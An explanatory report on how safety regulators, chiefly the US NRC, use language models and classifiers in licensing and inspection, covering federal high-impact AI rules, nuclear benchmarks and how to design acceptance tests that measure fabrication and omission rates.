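# How safety regulators use AI in licensing and inspection: risks and safeguards

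## Licensing, inspection and the AI tools regulators now use

A safety regulator is a public body that licenses hazardous activities or products and inspects the organizations responsible for them. Much of its work is reading. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug sends the regulator thousands of pages of analysis, and specialists check them against the law, technical guidance and the regulator's earlier decisions. Some regulators now do part of this reading with language models, which are AI systems trained on text that generate text in answer to a prompt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, fuel plants and uses of radioactive material, began using one in 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced its own, Elsa, the same year.

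### A reactor application from filing to decision

The Kemmerer Power Station, a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming, went through the NRC's usual licensing stages. Before an applicant files, NRC staff meet with it and sometimes read draft chapters of the application. In *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, two NRC office directors, Kock and Bowman (2025), credit a trial of this early reading at fuel facilities with cutting the estimated schedule and cost by more than half.

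When the application arrives, the staff carry out an acceptance review to check that it covers every required subject in enough depth for specialists to start work. They assess whether the analysis is correct later, in the full review. If they accept the application, the NRC publishes a schedule and an estimate of the hours the full review will take. It scheduled 19 months for Kemmerer, after shortening an earlier schedule, and 18 months for the Long Mott plant in Texas.

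In the technical review, specialists in reactor physics, structures, earthquakes, electrical systems and other fields each review the chapters in their own subject. A reviewer who cannot confirm a claim in the application can follow up in several ways. The most demanding is a request for additional information, a formal question that the applicant must answer. In an audit, the staff read supporting calculations that the applicant keeps in its own files. In a request for confirmatory information, the staff ask the applicant only to confirm a point that they think they already understand. Kock and Bowman recommend this as faster and cheaper than a request for additional information.

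These exchanges take up a large part of a review. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, charted more than 1,200 documents from the case files of advanced reactors and found that formal requests, audits and confirmations dominate the NRC's dealings with applicants. He contrasts the licensing of the NuScale small reactor around 2020, which took seven years and cost $500 million, with the year and a half that a 2025 presidential order now allows.

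The review ends in a safety evaluation, which is the regulator's written finding, with reasons, on whether the application meets the safety requirements. Reviewers now do much of the writing early in the schedule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts outside the staff, then gives its own opinion. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, the agency has refocused the committee's reviews on novel and noteworthy issues. Another team studies the environmental effects. For a new reactor, the Commission, a small group of appointed members who head the agency, decides by vote whether to issue the permit.

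### An inspection from plan to finding

After a plant starts up, the NRC must check that the licensee, the organization that holds the license, follows the license's terms. Under the reactor oversight process, which dates from 2000, every operating plant goes through a baseline inspection program. Resident inspectors work at the site, and specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection or radiation safety.

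Inspectors can't look at everything, so the written procedure for each subject sets a number of samples, which the inspector chooses by their importance to safety and by what has gone wrong before. Suppose an inspector chooses an emergency diesel generator, which powers the cooling pumps when the grid fails. The inspector reads maintenance records, earlier inspection reports and the log in which workers enter problems, then goes to the generator, watches a test and talks to the people who run it. If the records show that the plant skipped a test its license requires, the inspector has to judge whether the lapse is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding, and the NRC grades it by color, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red.

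The inspector presents the finding to the plant's managers, and the NRC publishes a report. The licensee corrects the fault, and inspectors check the correction on a later visit. Findings also influence how much extra inspection the NRC plans for the plant in the next cycle.

Details of both procedures may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its rules for reactor licensing and oversight. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the proposal as a response to the 2025 order. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the wider rewriting of rules to last well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

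### How a text tool answers a question

A language model on its own answers from patterns in its training text, and a particular license amendment may never have been part of that text. Retrieval adds a search. In the usual design, software cuts every document in a collection into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an employee types a question, the software makes a vector for the question and compares it with the vectors of the passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

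cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is a passage's vector, and a value near 1 means a close match. The software gives the model the best matches, say ten, along with the question and some standing instructions. The model then writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the question, the passages and the answer so far, and picks one of the likely ones.

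That last step can produce fabrication (often called hallucination), which is output that states a source, fact or value that does not exist. This happens because the model picks likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. For example, recent documents in ADAMS, the NRC's electronic archive, have numbers such as ML25269A196, and a model can easily generate a number in this format that belongs to no document. Retrieval lowers the risk, because the passages it finds often contain the correct words for the model to copy, but it does not remove it. If an employee asks for a pressure limit at one reactor and the search returns passages about a similar one, the model may attribute the second reactor's limit to the first.

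Omission, the failure to report a relevant problem or passage, often starts in the search, before the model writes its answer. If the software passes on ten passages and the decisive one ranks fourteenth, the model cannot use it. A passage can rank low because it uses the phrase "loss of all alternating current power" where the question uses "station blackout", or because a scanner garbled a table. Splitting a document into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. The model can also leave out a point that the search did find. A reader can look up a doubtful citation, but nothing on the screen shows that something is missing.

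Regulators also use AI that doesn't write text. A classifier is a program that learns from cases people have labeled how to sort new cases into groups. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a September 2025 workshop agenda with a talk on using machine learning to identify events involving human performance in licensee event reports, which plants must send the NRC after certain incidents. Risk scoring uses much the same technique. The program weights features of a site, such as its past violations, and combines them into a number used to rank sites or firms by their predicted chance of a violation or failure.

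A score can put a dangerous site near the bottom of the list, but it cannot contain a citation to a document that does not exist. Its mistakes are fairly easy to count once the true outcomes are known. For example, if 100 old reports involved human error and the classifier flagged 80 of them, it missed 20. Mistakes in a prose answer are harder to find because one sentence may be wrong when the others are right, so somebody has to check the answer against the sources.

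### What the NRC has deployed, and what it is still testing

US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *How We Are Using AI*, last reviewed in January 2026, has four entries and excludes classified, sensitive and research uses.

| Tool | Purpose in the NRC's description | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Retrieving and generating text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work | Deployed |
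| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Routine administrative tasks and communication | Deployed |
| USAi | Secure access to several companies' language models through one service | Pre-deployment |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Testing leading models and learning their limits | Pre-deployment |

A tool counts as "deployed" if the agency actively authorizes or uses it, so the label doesn't show how many reviewers use it or how often.

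SimplifAI, the NRC's own chatbot, launched in August 2025 and runs on an OpenAI model. Employees type questions on an internal website, and the tool answers from NRC documents instead of the web, as FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) explains. The developers built in context, including the agency's mission and its principles of good regulation, so users don't have to write elaborate prompts. Use is voluntary. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told the government technology outlet MeriTalk that employees may enter drafts and other non-public material because the model runs inside the agency's own environment. NRC staff may also use public chatbots, but the rules forbid entering anything non-public.

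The inventory describes Copilot as an office aid, but Kock and Bowman wrote in August 2025 that staff were using Copilot Chat to research precedents and compare documents in licensing reviews. They also reported a pilot of the agency's internal generative AI tool on an application for a new enrichment facility, a plant that raises the share of fissile uranium in reactor fuel.

Four entries is a small number for a federal agency. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, listed nearly 450 uses, and the Department of Justice listed 315. Sall told FedScoop in March 2026 that the entries each combine multiple uses, saying, "We have a lot of different use cases, but we rolled them up." She said most of the uses were still pilots, and that the tests of OpenAI's and Google's models involved only public data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the inventory which licensing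 tasks have involved AI, or whether its use in a given task is experimental or routine.

The planning documents name more specific tasks but are less clear about how far along each one is. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, then the chief AI officer, lists reviews of power uprates (applications to run a reactor at higher output), license renewals, repeat reviews of advanced reactor designs, environmental reviews and inspection preparation. It presents these as uses the agency is either implementing or developing, without marking which are which. *NRC's AI Journey*, a set of slides from the same month by Flanders and Sall (2025), lists activities for 2026 that include an acceptance review tool and a pilot of AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own).

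A year later, the NRC had made less progress on those plans than the slides might suggest. At the agency's September workshop, Caroline Carusone, who became chief AI officer in June 2026, gave Copilot and SimplifAI as examples of current tools and said the NRC was "exploring" efficiencies from AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported from the same event that a refreshed strategy, with goals for 2027 and beyond, was months away. As of 4 November 2026, the NRC's web page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), still listed the September 2025 plan as the agency's published strategy. The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The agency states that the new term refers to the same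 technologies.

The 2025 plan remains the best guide to what the NRC intends to measure. Flanders promises indicators under seven headings: productivity, adoption of use cases, workforce, data readiness, governance, innovation and public confidence. The accuracy of the tools' answers is not a separate heading. Carusone told the September workshop that she wants employees to know how to validate an output, how to challenge it and when human judgment must override it. Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, had gone further in March, saying in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that subject experts are "always validating" what the tools produce. These statements describe an intention and a habit, but they don't measure how many errors the experts find.

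### Nuclear regulators in other countries

The NRC is one of many nuclear regulators trying these tools. On 25 and 26 March 2026, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which OECD countries cooperate on nuclear matters, brought together regulators and AI experts from 15 member countries and from international organizations. According to the NEA (2026), they presented tools that write summaries and presentations or retrieve information from regulatory documents, as well as uses of AI to improve simulations. Some of the tools were in use and others were in development, but the NEA does not say which.

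Participants agreed that AI does best on narrow tasks, that a regulator should set clear criteria for success and write its own procedures for using AI, and that human expertise remains essential for decisions. They also discussed running models on the regulator's own computers, which might address concerns about cybersecurity and control of data. These are reasonable lessons from practice, but the account gives no error rates or time savings for comparing different countries' tools. The NEA plans a brochure with fuller findings.

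Paolo Picca, innovation lead at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), described three trials of language models in an interview with Hall, *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*. One simplifies ONR's guidance documents. Another tries to capture experienced inspectors' knowledge for new employees and colleagues. The third, which comes closest to a safety decision, helps inspectors find key information in a safety case, the documents in which a licensee argues that its plant is safe. Picca said that inspectors would keep their role in assessments and decisions. He described all three uses as trials or experiments, so none counts as a deployed tool.

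ONR's better-known AI project was a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets a regulator and companies discuss a new technology before any formal application. In it, ONR examined AI that licensees might use to sort radioactive waste and to test components without damaging them. ONR (2026) reported in May that the existing regulatory framework could accommodate a wider range of such uses than industry had first proposed, and that it was paying for further training of inspectors. The training may help ONR's staff judge AI in general, but the sandbox did not test how well a language model reads a safety case.

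### Why regulators want the tools

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic give similar reasons for using AI, starting with the quantity of text. ADAMS, the NRC's document archive, holds decades of past decisions, and a reviewer who finds the right precedent quickly has more time for the engineering. Sall told MeriTalk that the NRC is still repairing gaps in the archive's metadata, the labels that tell a search what each document is. Until those gaps are repaired, they will also limit any AI tool that searches the archive.

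Applicants may also produce applications faster than reviewers can read them. In a demonstration in early 2026, a tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day. The Department of Energy says a team usually needs four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Guerra and Khlaaf, in a critical study for the AI Now Institute, doubt that language models will speed up licensing in this way. Even if the drafts are good, the regulator still has to read them.

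Regulators also use these tools to retain what experts know when they retire. According to the NRC inventory, SimplifAI preserves institutional knowledge that could be lost as staff leave, and Picca gave the same motive for ONR's trial. The concern is immediate at the NRC, which is losing staff faster than normal, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. But a retrieval tool can return only what somebody wrote down, and part of what an experienced inspector knows (which pump at which plant has always given trouble, which phrase in an application usually hides a weak calculation) may not be in any document. ONR's trial aims to record that knowledge before the people who have it leave.

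In September 2026, Carusone described success as an inspector with less administrative work, a reviewer who finds information faster and a new employee who can draw on decades of experience. She added that this must not compromise the quality or independence of the NRC's decisions. Sall puts more weight on speed. She told MeriTalk that AI data centers have raised demand for electricity, which has increased the pressure to process applications faster. She sees the agency's own use of AI as a way to keep up "without sacrificing rigor".

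It is harder to establish whether the tools save much time. Sall said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews, which Graham (2026) reported under the headline *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. But reviews were getting shorter before SimplifAI existed. Kock and Bowman report that the time to review licensing actions for operating reactors fell by 18 percent, and the hours by 6 percent, in the year after the NRC changed its scheduling method in fiscal year 2024. Since then the agency has also set shorter deadlines, cut its estimates of time and hours by at least 15 percent and started drafting safety evaluations earlier. Because these changes overlap, a fall in average review time is not enough to determine how much of the gain comes from AI. Comparing similar applications reviewed with and without the tool would give a better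 estimate.

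## Choosing tasks for AI and testing the tools

A language model that writes acceptable meeting notes can also write a finding that a reactor's emergency cooling is adequate. A mistake in the notes can be corrected with an email, but an error in the finding may stay in a license for decades. A regulator therefore has to approve the tool for each task separately, and test it on each task that matters.

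### Sorting tasks by what an error would do

Staff can sort tasks by asking which decision the AI output will inform, how serious an error would be if it reached that decision, and who would notice the error first. A useful answer to the last question is someone who will have the source open and a reason to read it. It is easy to name whoever signs the document instead, but that person may miss the error. A manager who reads an AI summary may spot a wrong sentence, but can't tell that one is missing without knowing the original.

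If an AI tool's output won't inform a decision, a check by its author is enough. Otherwise, staff write down the worst false statement and the worst omission the output could plausibly contain, and trace how each would affect the decision. If someone who already reads the source would catch both errors, the regulator can use the tool once it passes a test. If nobody would, the regulator has to add such a reader or not use the tool. The table applies this method to five licensing tasks.

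| Task | Decision it feeds | Worst plausible error | Who would notice | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of a meeting with an applicant | Usually none | The notes misstate what the applicant promised | Both sides, on reading the notes | Use; participants correct the notes |
| Search for earlier decisions | How a reviewer treats a technical question | The search misses a decision that points the other way | Perhaps the applicant, perhaps nobody | Test, then use alongside an ordinary search |
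| Completeness check on a new application | Whether to start the full review | The tool reports a missing subject as present | Specialists, weeks later | Test, then use; a person confirms each gap |
| Comparison with a design approved earlier | Which chapters receive a detailed review | The tool fails to report an important change | Possibly nobody | Test, then use; reviewers also read a sample of "unchanged" chapters |
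| Draft safety finding | Whether to issue the license | A wrong conclusion with convincing reasons | The reviewer, after doing the analysis independently | The reviewer decides first; the tool helps with wording |

When an AI tool for comparing designs reports no change in a chapter, the specialist has a reason not to open that chapter at all. This risk is easy to underestimate because the comparison looks like clerical work. Specialists have some reason to question a draft safety finding, because they have to sign it.

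The answers also depend on circumstances. For example, meeting notes matter more if they are the only record of an applicant's promise to add a backup pump. Staff should therefore classify each specific use, considering the documents involved and who will read the output, and classify it again if people start using the output for something else.

### High-impact AI in US federal rules

US agencies must also apply a legal test set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as memorandum M-25-21, covers independent regulators such as the NRC as well as the FDA's parent department. It classes AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six kinds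 of interest, including human health and safety, and critical infrastructure or public safety. Nearly every licensing decision by a safety regulator affects at least one of these two, so the hard part is deciding whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

OMB also lists 15 groups of purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact. None of them mentions licensing. The closest is the design, construction or testing of equipment that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. An agency could argue that reviewing a design is different from designing. If that is correct, the presumption does not apply, and the agency does not have to justify a lower rating in writing to its chief AI officer. It still has to apply the general definition of high-impact AI, because the list is not exhaustive.

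An agency with a high-impact tool must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the tool in a way that reflects real use and complete a written impact assessment. An employee who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor its performance, train the people who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet them.

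An agency can avoid the practices through a waiver or a pilot exemption. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption may matter more at the NRC, whose chief data officer said in March 2026 that most of its uses were still pilots. OMB sets no maximum length for a pilot, so a tool could influence real reviews for some time before the full requirements apply.

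M-25-21 appears to still be in force. The Office of Personnel Management applied it to hiring in August 2026. The Department of Homeland Security used M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI in a directive it revised in September, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The presidential order of 29 September on "super intelligence" does not require agencies to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

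### Whether "only assisting" takes a tool outside the definition

Regulators usually describe their text tools as aids to a person who makes the decision. The memorandum gives some support for treating such tools as lower-risk, since OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be used in a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. But OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A human signature is therefore not enough to show that a tool is lower-risk, and the agency has to ask what the person who signed relied on.

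OPM's memo on hiring comes closest to an official answer. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI can find, extract and summarize information about job applicants without being a principal basis for the decision, if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials approve the output without reviewing the record, the use is high-impact. The memo does not govern licensing, but it interprets the same words in M-25-21.

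OPM's test can give different results for two people using the same tool in a license review. Suppose two reviewers receive an AI summary of a 200-page chapter on flooding. One uses the summary to find her way around the chapter, which she reads, and checks the flood levels, so the tool has assisted her. The other reads only the summary and sees nothing troubling in it. The summary is then a principal basis for his finding, even though he writes the finding himself.

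A tool stays outside the definition of high-impact if staff read the material independently, but that reading is often the work the tool was meant to save. A regulator can still save time on finding passages, formatting and wording. If it claims large savings on the reading itself, it should expect to treat the tool as high-impact.

OPM's treatment of completeness checks in hiring is also relevant to the acceptance review of a license application. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, OPM generally does not consider a check of a hiring file high-impact if the AI is not the basis for approving, delaying or rejecting a selection. By the same reasoning, a tool that lists possible gaps in an application for staff to confirm would not be high-impact. It would become high-impact if the regulator sent an application back because of the list and nobody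 had checked whether the listed items were missing.

OPM wrote its memo to encourage more use of AI. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" and were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) reports that agencies must still regularly validate the tools they rate as not high-impact. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep testing such tools.

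It is hard to establish how the NRC and the FDA rate their own tools. In NRC (2025), the agency presents its strategic plan as a response to M-25-21 and promises safeguards and human judgment "in all agency activities", but gives no rating for SimplifAI or Copilot. In the agency's 2024 compliance plan, written for an earlier memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, NRC officials said they had compared the type of AI, the data and the desired outcome of each use with the official lists of risky purposes. They also said they did not intend to grant waivers or write their own AI code. The NRC launched SimplifAI eleven months after that plan, so the plan is a poor guide to how it rates the tool.

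The public record is no clearer for the FDA's Elsa. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and varied substantially in how many they called high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of that variation must come from differences in the agencies' work, and some may come from different readings of "principal basis". An outsider can't tell how much comes from each without seeing the reasons for each rating.

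### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's directive

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a smaller nuclear regulator that independently oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defense nuclear facilities, has published a directive with stricter rules. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) dates the directive to 29 December 2025, but the text on the Board's website, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 29 January 2026 as the date of approval.

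The directive bars staff from using generative AI output in a decision or work product until a qualified employee has independently evaluated it. The output may never be the "sole or primary basis" for an agency action. Staff who use a citation from an AI answer must open the source and confirm that the tool quoted or interpreted it correctly. They should check more carefully when the use is more important, and they remain responsible for the accuracy of their work, however much of it a tool wrote.

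New uses go through an AI Council with legal, cybersecurity and user representatives. The council decides whether the use is high-impact under M-25-21, assesses its risks and makes a recommendation to the Board's executive director of operations, who approves or rejects it. The Board will not allow any high-impact use until it has written the minimum practices and controls for such uses. The Board logs inputs and outputs with the time of each, so that investigators can reconstruct what a tool produced.

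The federal definition still matters at the Board despite these rules. OMB refers to "a principal basis", and a decision can have several. An AI analysis might be one of three main reasons for a safety recommendation without being the primary one. The Board's own rule would permit that, but the analysis could still count as high-impact, in which case the Board couldn't use it until the extra controls were in place. The directive calls for the council to describe the piloting or testing that a new use needs, but it sets no passing score.

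### Where the model runs

Confidentiality limits which models an agency can use. Reactor applications contain designs that a company wants to keep from its competitors, and sometimes details of security systems that could help an attacker. Entering a document into a public chatbot sends its text to computers outside the agency's control, and both the NRC and the Board forbid doing this with non-public material. For such material, an agency can use a government-authorized cloud service or an on-premise model, which runs on the agency's own machines.

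Cloud services give staff access to the largest commercial models without the agency having to buy hardware, but the agency must rely on contracts and security controls to protect the text those models process. DNFSB requires any cloud system that handles non-public information to have federal security authorization at the Moderate level or higher. The system must encrypt controlled information in storage and in transit, and nobody may use the Board's inputs or outputs to train public or commercial models. OMB recommends that every agency's contracts let vendors train on agency data only with express permission.

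On-premise models keep the text inside the building. They usually have to be open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that others can run them. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) argue that many utilities and national laboratories cannot send plant documents to an outside company, so a commercial model's high score is of little use to them. They ran their own system on one workstation with no network connection. Running a model locally also lets an auditor inspect the model, its training text and its search index in one place. However, the agency has to maintain the machines and may have to accept a weaker model.

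Neither arrangement solves every confidentiality problem. If a search index mixes documents from competing applicants, a tool might put one company's design value into a question for another, wherever the model runs. The search therefore has to apply the documents' access permissions. DNFSB keeps classified information out of every AI application on its network. It also lists the risk that a tool could accidentally generate classified information, which can happen when someone combines facts that are harmless separately.

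### What nuclear benchmarks measured in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how much current models know about nuclear engineering. In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,239 questions based on a standard textbook. Of these, 750 were true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 required a number and 283 required a short phrase. The selected results below show the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs of each model.

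| Model | True or false | Numeric | Short phrase | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

The top scorer, gpt-oss-120B, is an open-weight model, so an agency that hosts its own model may lose little textbook knowledge. The true-or-false scores overstate what the models know, because guessing gets half of such questions right. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a model that scores 80 percent knows only 60 percent of the answers.

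Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on 14 past papers of the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC once set for future reactor operators. The multiple-choice exam covered reactor theory, components and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80 percent. On its own, the model answered 51.94 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it further on other NRC questions with worked explanations, and had it search Department of Energy handbooks while answering. This version averaged 79.77 percent and passed 8 of the 14 papers. Some of the training questions were earlier versions of exam questions with different wording, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

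Newer models will probably do better on both tests, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can review an application. An exam question specifies what to look for, while a reviewer with a 300-page chapter has to notice, without a prompt, that the analysis never considers the failure of a particular valve. Yuchi and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that a model could answer without a source document, but a review depends on what a particular document contains or leaves out. The operator exam also excluded site-specific rules, technical specifications (the operating limits in a plant's license) and emergency procedures, which are central to much licensing work.

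The scoring also allows errors that are too large for safety analysis. Yuchi and colleagues accepted numeric answers within 15 percent of the reference, to allow for rounding and slightly different constants. If the correct value is 2,200, an answer of 2,500 passes. A reviewer checking a pressure against a limit can't accept such an error, though it may be reasonable in a textbook exercise. The benchmarks can still help a regulator rule out weak models, such as one that gets 3 percent of calculations right, before specialists spend time on a proper test.

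### Running an acceptance test

In an acceptance test, the regulator tries the tool on its own documents and task before reviewers rely on it. OMB requires agencies to test AI before deploying it for high-impact uses. If an agency has no access to a vendor's model or code, it can send questions to the service and study the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data. OMB does not set a sample size or a passing score, so the regulator has to choose both.

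Suppose a regulator wants a tool that finds errors in application chapters. Specialists take chapters from a completed review and add deliberate errors, called seeded defects. They might change the unit on a pump's flow rate, remove a load from a structural calculation, cite a withdrawn edition of a standard or make a table contradict the text. They record where each defect is and what a correct report of it must include. Colleagues who don't know where the defects are then run the tool with the instructions that reviewers will use.

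Newly seeded defects make a better test than errors that reviewers found years ago. The NRC publishes much of its correspondence with applicants, so a model may have been trained on the old questions and answers. The vendor shouldn't see the seeded defects before the test. OMB advises agencies to make sure that developers do not train their systems on the test data, because the scores would then overstate how well the system works in practice.

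The testers count omissions and fabrications separately. For omissions, they divide the number of seeded defects the tool missed by the number they planted. For fabrications, they check sources, facts and values in the tool's output and divide the number that are invented by the number checked. Suppose the tool finds 54 of 60 defects, and 190 of the 200 items checked are genuine. Combining the two gives 244 correct out of 260, or 94 percent, which obscures that the tool missed one defect in ten. The testers should also record false alarms on sound passages, since a tool could find every defect by flagging every paragraph.

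A small test can make a poor tool look perfect. Let *p* be the tool's true miss rate and *n* the number of seeded defects. If the misses are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence, the testers set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool finds all 60 defects in a test, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.9 percent for its miss rate. A tool that misses about one defect in 20 would still have roughly a 5 percent chance of finding all 60. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 defects, again with no misses. The table also includes tests with a single miss, for which the calculation adds the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none.

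| Seeded defects | Misses | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

Sorting the tasks helps regulators decide which limit on the miss rate to demand. A possible miss rate of 5 percent may be acceptable for a search tool that reviewers use alongside their ordinary search, but it is harder to accept in a tool that decides which chapters nobody will read closely. If an application contained 40 real defects, that rate would mean about two misses on average. The stricter test takes more work, however. If each defect takes an hour to plant and document, 300 of them would take one specialist nearly two months.

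These limits apply only to defects like those in the test. Catching 300 unit errors, for example, does not show that a tool can catch other kinds of defect. Testers therefore need a realistic mixture, and reviewers' past questions to applicants are a good guide to what to include. Planting many defects in one badly scanned file weakens the test, because a single reading failure could hide them all and the misses would no longer be independent. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should run each document several times and count a defect as missed if any run misses it. The repeated runs do not increase *n*.

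Regulators need separate test results for familiar and novel designs. Most US licensing documents concern reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a tool has far fewer earlier documents to draw on for a sodium-cooled plant such as Kemmerer. If a tool finds all 60 defects in a test, 50 in water-cooled designs and 10 in sodium-cooled ones, the combined result suggests a miss rate below 5 percent. But the sodium-cooled results alone are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26 percent. To apply the 5 percent limit to both kinds of reactor, the regulator needs to test the tool on about 60 defects in each.

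### Testing again after a change

An acceptance test applies to the system as it was when the regulator tested it, and that system may soon change. A vendor can replace the model behind a cloud service, and the agency's own developers can rewrite the standing instructions, add documents or change how the software divides them into passages. OMB requires impact assessments of high-impact AI to include plans for reassessing the system after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But the agency may not know whether a change is significant until it repeats the test.

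The effects of further training can be hard to predict. Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the handbooks for retrieval, one that followed the documents' structure and one that cut them into pieces of fixed size. The original model did better with passages that followed the structure, but after further training it did better with fixed-size pieces. A regulator that kept the best search settings for the original model would have had the wrong ones for the retrained model.

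Retesting is easier to plan with an on-premise model, which stays the same until the agency's staff replace it. With a cloud service, the regulator needs a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and access to the old version during testing. White House contracting guidance requires vendors to supply documentation on training and risks, along with benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A regulator can use those scores to spot a new model that is worse in general, but they don't measure how many defects the model misses in a license application.

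One workable routine is to test the tool on 60 defects after every change, however small, and on the full set of 300 when the model is new. Testers should replace some of the defects each time, because developers tend to fix the particular failures they have seen.

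## Reviewing license applications with AI

Applications for power uprates, which let a reactor run at higher output, are the clearest public example of how the NRC uses AI in a real review. Higher output changes temperatures, pressures and flows throughout the plant. The NRC has approved 172 uprates since 1977, and more than 70 percent of reactor licensees plan to request one in the coming years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff*.

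A power uprate review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of specialists. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, describes two "companions" within SimplifAI, one for project managers and one for technical reviewers. Each has a standing message that sets its rules and goals, a curated collection of documents, and prewritten prompts. Staff are testing the technical prompts on current applications. Nakanishi gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

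### Checking that an application is complete

During the acceptance review, the project manager gives the tool the application and a list of required subjects. The tool returns a table showing where the application covers each one.

AI tools commonly mistake a mention of a subject for the required analysis. Suppose an application must analyze how the plant would cope with a loss of all alternating current power. One section has the right title, but its text says that the applicant will send the analysis in March. A tool that relies on headings will report the analysis as present. The project manager can catch this error by opening the page that the table cites. If the tool instead reports an analysis as missing when it is in an attachment under another name, the manager will usually find the mistake sooner, because they have a reason to check before telling the applicant about a gap.

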